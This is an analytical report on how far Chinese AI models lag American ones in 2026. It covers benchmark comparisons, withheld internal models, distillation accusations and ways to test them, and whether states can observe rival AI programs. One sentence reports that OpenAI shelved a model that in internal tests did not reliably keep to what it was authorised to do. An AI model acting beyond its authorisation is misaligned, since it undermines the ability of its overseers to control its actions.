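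In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used similar methods to evaluate a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier. In cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, it matched one released four months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute tested cyber skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models.

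Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and counts how long ago the best American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025.

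In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some people concluded that China had caught up. On Epoch's index, the commentator scaling01 (2026) placed K3 between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, the same method gave a lag of less than two months.

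| Chinese models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best on each day, 2023–2025 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, including unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Software, science, mathematics and cyber | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber only, two evaluators | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
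| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |

### Why the answers run from three months to nine

The choice of tests makes the largest difference to how far behind a model appears. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was only about two months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI found that V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

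The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. CAISI does belong to one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Two months later it reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which an agency set on showing a widening gap would have had little reason to do.

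Artificial Analysis gives more than half the weight in its index to agentic tasks (multi-step work done with little guidance) and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 is good at both. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports much worse results. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run code of its choice on the target. The best American models achieved it about 20 times. A single estimate of how many months Kimi K3 is behind therefore averages over skills in which it was nearly level and skills in which it was far behind.

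The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. On 30 March 2026 the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2 points. An American model, GPT-5, had passed that level the previous August, so by Epoch's rule the lag was nearly eight months. The next day Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 149.4. That was within a point of GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5 Pro, so the lag was now counted from Gemini 3 Pro in November and fell to just over four months. The 1.2-point difference between the two Chinese scores was smaller than the margin of error on either one.

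Analysts also use "lag" to mean either how long ago the leader was where the follower is now or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January. At 14 points a year, a follower needs about seven months to gain eight points. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure, but expected Chinese models to need 11 months from its launch to match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger American model that Anthropic had not released to the public.

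The often-quoted three-month figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI comparison, also of open-weight and closed models. It is a fair substitute for the lag between countries only while China's best models are open-weight. In March 2026, the best Chinese model on the index, Qwen 3.6 Plus, was available only through an online service.

Percentages are even less informative. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap in April at 2.7%. In the autumn, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. When two models already answer most questions correctly, even a large difference in ability changes their scores by only a few points.

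Other reports that autumn described a growing gap. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The article forecasts that the lag will reach up to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation. Because the nine-month figure is a forecast, it isn't directly comparable to CAISI's eight months.

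Excluding percentages, forecasts and the developers' own tests, most of the 2026 results show a lag of four to eight months between models that outsiders could test.

### What American laboratories have kept inside

Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented case of a developer keeping a strong model from the public. Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it for selected organisations on 7 April. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, about three and a half months after staff first had access to Mythos Preview. However, scaling01 warns that the version staff used in February may not have been the one Anthropic later described.

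During those months, tests of Anthropic's public models underestimated what the company had. Opus 4.8, the strongest public model, came out at the end of May and scored 61% on PortBench, while Mythos Preview, which was not public, scored 80%. In developing software exploits, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

A competitor came close to Mythos Preview well before Anthropic released its successor. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, two months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. It was still well behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, with 41%. An outsider who could not test Mythos Preview could have learned quite a lot about it by testing GPT-5.5.

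OpenAI has held models back too. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, so outsiders can establish a minimum level of ability for a model they have never used. Outsiders can't tell how many failed attempts OpenAI left out or how much computing each result took.

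#### The view from Beijing

Chinese analysts have a harder time establishing even a minimum estimate of what American labs can do. CAISI can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers for as long as it likes. A tester in Beijing can use the leading American models only through services that their developers control and that block some requests. CAISI measured the cyber skills of American models on versions the public can't get, with these external safeguards switched off, so a Chinese tester would probably record lower scores for the same models.

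Americans publish a lot about their models, which partly makes up for what Beijing cannot see. CAISI listed Mythos Preview's scores beside those of the public models, and Anthropic described the model in a long technical document. But a Chinese analyst making a worst-case estimate in October 2026 could cite three real examples: a shelved model, an unreleased model that does mathematics, and several months of secret model use at Anthropic. An American making the same argument about China has to rely more on conjecture.

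### How long do Chinese developers wait?

There is little public evidence of how long Chinese developers keep finished models before releasing them, and most of it is indirect, such as release dates. Z.ai released six main models between September 2025 and August 2026, usually two to three months apart. Epoch AI scored GLM-4.7, from December, at 143.9 and GLM-5.2, from June, at 152.0.

If Z.ai had been holding its models back for six months, it would already have had one as good as GLM-5.2 in December. It would then have chosen to release a model eight points weaker on 22 December, just before going public on 8 January 2026. This is possible, but a company about to raise money has a strong reason to show investors its best model.

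Competition also gives Chinese developers a reason to release their best models. According to Mint, China has more than 1,100 language models, and their developers are in a price war. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 and has since announced plans for a second share listing, in Shanghai. A developer in this position loses customers and attention while it holds back a better model. Commercial pressure would matter less if Beijing ordered a company to keep a model secret.

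A long gap between releases can mean that a developer lacks the means to train a better model, so it doesn't show that the developer is hiding one. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. The next release can help distinguish the two explanations. DeepSeek went nearly five months between V3.2 and V4 Pro, and its score rose by 2.8 points, compared with the roughly 5.5 expected at the usual pace. The release therefore gave no sign that DeepSeek had been holding back better models.

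Kimi K3 fits the suspicion better. It scored 6.3 points above Moonshot's previous best model, released less than three months earlier, which is about twice the usual gain. But K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and its size may explain much of the jump without any long period of secret progress.

### How much could a delay hide?

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer improves at a steady rate and releases each model after the same delay, its best internal model is ahead of its best released one by:

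hidden lead = yearly gain × delay in years

A model held back for six months is therefore about seven points better than the released one. The table also includes scaling01's estimate of 25 points a year for Anthropic, the fastest-improving lab in that analysis.

| Delay before release | Hidden lead at 14 points a year | Hidden lead at 25 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 point | 2 points |
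| 3 months | 3.5 points | 6 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 12.5 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 25 points |

Mythos Preview allows a rough check of the formula, by which three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year should produce a hidden lead of about four points. When Anthropic's staff first got the model, the company's best public model was Opus 4.6, which scored about 155. Epoch had not scored Mythos Preview, but scaling01 estimated it at 161, with a 90% range from 158 to 166, so the hidden lead was probably about six points.

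The formula's estimate was low because models improve in steps. Kimi K3's step was also about six points. Someone who wants a cautious upper estimate could add one such step, which would raise the hidden lead after a six-month delay from seven points to about 13.

These leads are large compared with the lag between the countries. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it was about five points below Fable 5, the best American model on the index. Moonshot would have needed a delay of only four and a half months to have a model as good as Fable 5 inside. But this compares a hidden Chinese model with a public American one. A fair comparison has to allow for delays on both sides:

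internal gap = released gap + yearly gain × (American delay − Chinese delay)

If American labs hold models for three and a half months before releasing them, as with Mythos Preview, and Chinese labs hold theirs for one month, the gap between internal models would be about eight points, three more than the gap between released ones. For the two countries' internal models to be equal, Chinese labs would have to hold theirs for about eight months. Moonshot would then have had a model as good as Kimi K3 in November 2025, when it released one 11 points weaker.

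A stronger claim, that China is secretly 20 points ahead of its own released models, requires a release delay of 17 months if progress is 14 points a year. Someone defending the claim could assume faster progress inside the laboratory, which would shorten the delay, or assume that the hidden model belongs to a separate state program. Each assumption has consequences that outsiders can look for. A 17-month delay would mean many employees have used the better model while their company sold a much worse one. Faster internal progress should show up in later releases, and before that in the chips the laboratory uses for experiments. A state program would need its own chips and staff.

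### If AI speeds up AI research

The calculation assumes that a developer's unreleased models improve at the same rate as its released ones. That assumption would fail if a withheld model did much of the work of building its successor. A laboratory whose research ran twice as fast would gain 14 points in six months instead of the year the formula assumes. Its research could also speed up further with each new model, and outsiders would see none of this until it released one.

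The pace has changed before. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which could explain it without AI doing its own research. But an analyst who used the old rate to calculate a hidden lead would have underestimated it by almost half.

The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their own models are speeding up their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by the company's own models, and they do not measure how much faster the work gets done.

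Released models do not yet show a clear acceleration. The top score rose by about 15 points a year between September 2024 and August 2025, and at about the same rate from then until June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, about a point above that trend and well within the margin of error.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because laboratories release models months after they have them. Fable 5 was the top model in June, but Anthropic's staff had a model of similar strength in February, when by the company's own account Claude led almost none of its research. The scores so far therefore mostly reflect work that people led. If research sped up over the summer of 2026, and a laboratory releases its models after three to six months, the speedup would appear in its releases between the autumn and early 2027. Gains that stayed near 15 points a year through that period would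 be good evidence against a doubling, unless the laboratories had also begun to hold their models for longer.

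## What does distillation do to the evidence?

Some Chinese developers have trained AI models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, but outsiders do not know how much this has helped them. Distillation is a good reason to expect a rival to stay close behind, but it is weak evidence that the rival is secretly ahead, because a developer usually gains little from copying a model worse than its own. A worst-case estimate becomes much harder to falsify when its defenders switch between claiming that the rival is close behind and claiming that it is secretly ahead.

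### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves its answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to produce the rest. The developer needs the teacher's answers but not its parameters.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a small case of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They could then reuse the examples as often as they liked without querying OpenAI's models again.

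Besides answers, a teacher model can provide step-by-step reasoning that shows the student model how to approach a problem. It can also write practice tasks and grade the student's attempts. This helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and an automatic procedure rewards the successful attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way. It also says that distillation is a legitimate method that AI developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

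A model trained on another model's answers learns the other model's style more easily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small language models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to sound like ChatGPT, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But they remained less accurate, and on tasks that the training examples hardly covered, the training closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT.

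Reasoning seems to transfer much better when the examples contain the full working. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-parameter student model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, while R1, with about 20 times as many parameters, solved 79.8%. A model of the student's size trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47%. Mathematics is a favourable case because developers can check the answers and discard the wrong ones before training.

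### What the accusers have published

Anthropic has made the largest public claims. It does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says Chinese companies got around this with fraudulent accounts and resellers. In February 2026 it accused three companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. In September it added a much larger case involving Alibaba, according to a news report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station.

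| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Skills that Anthropic thinks the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Alibaba (May–July 2026) | Over 151 million | General improvement of its Qwen models |

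These figures all come from Anthropic's own records. The company says it identified the culprits from internet addresses, payment details and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies confirmed some of the cases. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its logs may be accurate, but nobody outside the company can check them. The figures are also counts of messages sent and don't measure how much a student model learned.

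OpenAI's claims are smaller and more cautious. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) reports attempts since early July to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but did not say how many users belonged to that group or how many attempts succeeded.

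On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They also listed which models each company had used, adding detail that the American AI companies had not published. But some of the agencies' evidence repeats Anthropic's, including a claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so an analyst should not count the two reports of it as independent.

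CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The number of tokens cannot establish this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the total, yet the 800,000 examples from R1 show that a small, well-chosen set can matter a lot. Showing that distillation is the core would require knowing how much worse the models would be without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

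The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction.

The House Select Committee on the CCP relied heavily on disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's R1 had "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with its own models. The committee's April 2026 report also describes the resale of access to American models, which outsiders can observe. One Chinese reseller advertised "model distillation training" as a main use of its service and counted Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among its customers. Another processed over $1 million of model use a day. This is good evidence that Chinese companies could get the American models' outputs, but weaker evidence of what they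 did with them.

The Reuters investigation relies least on the accusers' claims. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese authors openly describing distillation. In one paper, Alibaba's researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These documents establish that distillation is widespread, but not that it explains the performance of China's best models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

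### What the accused have replied

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. None of the six companies that the agencies named answered The Next Web's request for comment. Its article, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

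*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites the industry researcher Tian Feng, who argues that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms, which Tian's argument does not address. According to Reuters, Chinese officials told their American counterparts at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

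### How strong and weak models both become alarming

A strong Chinese model can be alarming if China's researchers caught up through their own skill, because they may soon overtake the Americans. Evidence that they copied American models makes them look less inventive, but it can be alarming too, because they can copy again after every American release. An article in Just Security, for example, argues that DeepSeek's apparent efficiency did not rest on engineering alone and calls the resulting picture "in some ways more troubling".

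An analyst can also dismiss a weak model as a decoy for a better one kept in-house, so nothing the developer releases reduces the concern.

A strong Chinese model release and a weak one cannot both be evidence for the same claim. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is secretly ahead, and that a strong release is 80% likely if China is ahead and 40% likely if it isn't. A strong release should raise the analyst's estimate from 30% to 46%, and a weak one should lower it to about 13%. An analyst who expects the estimate to rise in either case should have started with a higher one.

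Worst-case reasoning survives evidence of distillation because it involves more than one claim. It is worrying if China can keep up by copying, and also if China is secretly ahead, but evidence that it keeps up by copying mostly counts against its being ahead. The House committee concluded that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported equipment, foreign chips and skills taken from American models. An analyst who accepts this has much more reason to worry that China will keep following closely than that it is secretly ahead.

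The three readings predict different things.

| Reading | Tasks unlike those it could copy | After a new foreign release | After losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent skill | About as strong as elsewhere | No special improvement | Progress continues |
| Dependence on copying | Noticeably weaker | Gains in the new model's best skills | Progress slows over several releases |
| A decoy | Any result is possible | Little need to copy the new model | Little change in the hidden model |

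The decoy theory doesn't clearly predict how well a model will perform on tasks, so test scores alone are at most weak evidence against it. The theory does imply that the developer has better models than the ones it is copying, and the developer's behaviour can contradict that.

### Can outsiders tell a copied skill from an independent one?

#### New tasks

Evaluators can test a model on tasks whose answers its developer could not have copied, either because the tasks are new or because the American models refuse them. Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that a distilled model should do badly on such tasks. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so cyber skills should be harder to copy than ordinary programming.

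The results so far are mixed. Kimi K3 did far better on one general index than in tests of browser exploits, which is consistent with it depending on copying. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, lagging less in cyber skills than overall. Its cyber skills may have grown out of general programming ability, some of which Z.ai could have copied. Still, those skills are hard to explain if Z.ai's models can do only what they learned from American models.

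#### Benchmarks and practical work

A model that scores well on public tests and badly on practical ones may have copied answers without learning the skill behind them. DeepSeek V4, for example, nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public science test but did much worse on an unpublished programming test. Distillation from a stronger model could produce this result, but so could training on questions like the public ones.

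Evaluators can partly separate these explanations by rewriting familiar questions with new details. A model should do much worse on the new versions if it memorised the answers, but not if it learned the method. This tests whether the skill is real, but doesn't show where it came from. A student model that can find a flaw in a program is equally useful to its owner whether it learned from Claude or from its own attempts.

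#### Timing after foreign releases

If a company depends on copying, its models should improve soon after stronger foreign models become available. Release dates can also test particular accusations. The agencies say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public on 9 June 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives K3's release date as 16 July, 37 days later. DeepSeek needed about 57 days for V3's main training run, and K3 has four times as many parameters. So Moonshot had probably done most of K3's training before it could use Fable 5. Fable 5's answers could have improved the final stages but could hardly account for the whole model.

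The surge in requests that OpenAI reported on 24 and 25 July came after K3's release, so it cannot have contributed to the version that Moonshot released. Requests had begun on a smaller scale on 1 July.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a similar problem. They connect its campaign with V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. But most of the American models they list came out later, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so these could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also list several variants of GPT-4, some of which were available early enough, so the dates do not rule out copying for the original V3 and R1.

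Timing is less useful for showing that a company depends on copying in general, because American developers release strong models so often that almost any Chinese release will follow one within weeks. A better test would be to compare which skills improved. If a new American model is unusually good at operating a computer but little better at mathematics, a model distilled from it should improve in the same uneven way.

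#### Losing access

The most informative test of whether a company depends on distillation is how its next models perform after it loses access to the model it distills from. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic tightened its defences in 2026 and said early evidence showed a drop of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collected. If the Chinese companies depended on Claude, their next models should have fallen further behind.

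But the companies could switch to another teacher model. The same article cites a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm this. If the report is true, the companies valued foreign outputs enough to look for a replacement, but we can't use the cut to measure how well they would do without foreign outputs.

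Even a 99% cut in distillation may leave rival companies enough to learn from. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February, and a 99% cut would have left 160,000, slightly more than it attributed to DeepSeek. The rivals can also reuse old answers or buy other people's conversations with the models, a route that Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as elusive. The effect of a cut would therefore appear only over several releases. By then, new American chip restrictions might also have slowed these companies, so if they fell further behind, we couldn't tell which measure had caused it.

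#### Marked answers

A provider could also watermark its answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, placed a faint statistical pattern in one model's choice of words and trained a second model on the text. They could detect the pattern in the second model with high confidence even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

The FBI, NSA and CISA have advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, mainly to make the answers less useful. Alterations that leave a detectable mark in a model trained on them could also help test the accusations. If Moonshot publishes a model's parameters, independent researchers could look for the mark without relying on Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs. A developer could weaken the mark by rewording the answers or mixing in text from other models,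 so failing to find it would be weak evidence of innocence. Clearly detecting the mark would be much stronger evidence of distillation than similar phrasing, which a model can pick up from the many ChatGPT answers posted on the public internet.

None of these tests would measure how much copying improved a model. Someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the foreign outputs, and only the developer has the data to do that.

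### Does dependence imply a lag?

Developers can't distill from a model until they can query it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. For an outsider, that dependence suggests a limit on how advanced a rival can be, because a company that gets its most advanced skills from foreign models should usually have them later than the company it copies.

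A student's developer can switch teachers quickly, as MiniMax did in 24 hours. But it must still wait for the new teacher to become available, collect and filter the answers, train on them and test the result. Any skill that K3 learned from the public version of Fable 5 reached Moonshot's users at least 142 days after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, a similar model. Selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April, so an unauthorised user might have gained access to it before Fable 5 came out. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes only one distillation case that involved a model as strong as Fable or Mythos.

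A company's copying is also evidence of what it lacks. If Alibaba had built a much better model than Claude by the summer of 2026, it would have had little reason to send Claude up to 3 million messages a day for training. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude. That is weaker evidence that they lack skill, because a company might do it to free up its own chips. The argument depends on Anthropic's records, but anyone who cites them as proof of large-scale copying should accept this inference too.

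The ceiling applies only to the skills being distilled and the companies distilling them. Alibaba could copy programming skills from Claude while leading in another area, and a separate state program might not depend on Claude at all.

#### Using the saved compute for research

Distillation could help a follower overtake the laboratory it copies by freeing compute for original research. How much it helps depends on what the copying replaces. Suppose a laboratory spends 20% of its compute on final training runs and 80% on experiments. If copying halves the compute needed for the final runs, the share available for experiments rises from 80% to 90%, a gain of one-eighth.

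The gain is larger if copying also replaces experiments. Suppose half of the original 80 went into rediscovering what American laboratories already knew, which left 40 for new ideas. If the laboratory can copy those results instead, it can use all 90 for new ideas, more than twice as much as before. This is a serious objection to the claim that copying always leaves a company behind. But if a competitor with ten times the compute already used half of its experiments for new ideas, the laboratory would still have less than a quarter as much compute for them.

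#### Learning past the teacher

Reinforcement learning can also take a student beyond its teacher. DeepMind first trained its Go program AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved it by having it play against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Language models can improve in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Even a teacher that only grades the student's work may help the student surpass it, since recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one.

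A distilled model can be a good starting point for independent progress. DeepSeek's paper on R1 calls distillation economical and effective, but adds that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Both take a lot of compute, so a follower with few chips would struggle to build a large lead from a distilled model.

A company whose models had surpassed the ones it distilled from would also have less use for their answers in the skills where it led. If it released its best model, that model should outperform every foreign model the company could have queried during training. Kimi K3 did not, since it scored below Fable 5 on Epoch's index. If a later Chinese model did, that would be evidence that its developer had moved beyond copying, even if Anthropic could tell from its logs that the developer had started by copying.

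## Which observations could still set an upper limit?

Outsiders can put an upper limit on the size of a rival's AI program much more easily than on its capability. They can use chip production records to estimate the most chips a rival could have, and a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide. But without the rival's consent, they can observe almost nothing that would put an upper limit on how much capability it gets from its chips.

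### How much can states see?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expected states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Such threats can keep the peace only if each side knows roughly what the other is doing.

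In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states will know how far a rival's AI program has advanced. He mainly argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor proxies for progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. They might also count the chips correctly but miss a powerful new model design.

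Arnold sees three further problems. Progress could come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work takes place at many laboratories and sites. And spying can provoke a rival, especially since anything a spy learns about the rival's progress might help the spy's own country copy it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have such weak security that a capable state can find out what they know. They also cite projections that AI doing all its own research would still need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence and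 not a particular fault of MAIM.

This last reply may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help anyone check an estimate. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Hendrycks and Khoja have good reasons to think that a huge data centre is hard to hide, and a saboteur only needs to find a target. Arnold asks how a government would know when to attack, which depends on what the computers inside have produced.

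Arnold thinks China has the easier job of estimating its rival's program, because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. Chinese analysts may therefore learn about American methods from stolen files, while American analysts rely more on what they can count from outside the laboratories.

The table compares the main observables. Only one of them has a published detection rate, and that rate comes from a test on sites that nobody had tried to hide.

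| Observable | What it can establish | How it could mislead | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory production | Ceiling on a country's chips | Stockpiles, front companies | None |
| Chipmaking equipment | Ceiling on future production | Older or stockpiled machines | None |
| Power and heat | Ceiling for a known site | Private generators, similar industrial loads | None |
| Satellite images | Floor, and a ceiling on large visible sites | Disguise, small sites | 100% above 10 megawatts, in one test |
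| Procurement records | Floor | Secret purchases, resale | None |
| Staff movements | A warning only | Ordinary job changes | None |
| Defectors and leaks | Floor, sometimes for capability | Invented or planted stories | None |
| On-site inspection | Ceiling for the inspected site | Hidden rooms, undeclared sites | None |

### Chips and the machines that make them

Production records are the best source of an upper limit, because hidden data centres can't hold more chips than were made. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors with access to these few companies' records could track most of the world's supply. China's own chip industry is harder to monitor,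 but its memory supply limits its output.

The upper limit on the chips available to a Chinese state project is China's whole stock, less whatever outsiders can see in use elsewhere. Counting only the roughly one million chips worldwide with no known owner would set the limit too low. Another 1.12 million chips belong to owners in China that Epoch AI has not identified by name, and Beijing could also order known companies to hand over theirs.

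Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced most AI chips to their owners, but the data centres in its catalogue hold only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the world total. Epoch AI deliberately included only the largest sites, so a wider search would find more.

Chipmaking equipment limits how quickly a rival can add chips. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. A factory for simpler chips would be easier to hide, but still harder to hide than the data centres that used its chips. Chinese factories already make AI chips with older machines, so a count of ASML's newest machines would not set an upper limit on China's production. Machines already in a country can also keep working for years after imports stop.

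### Power and heat

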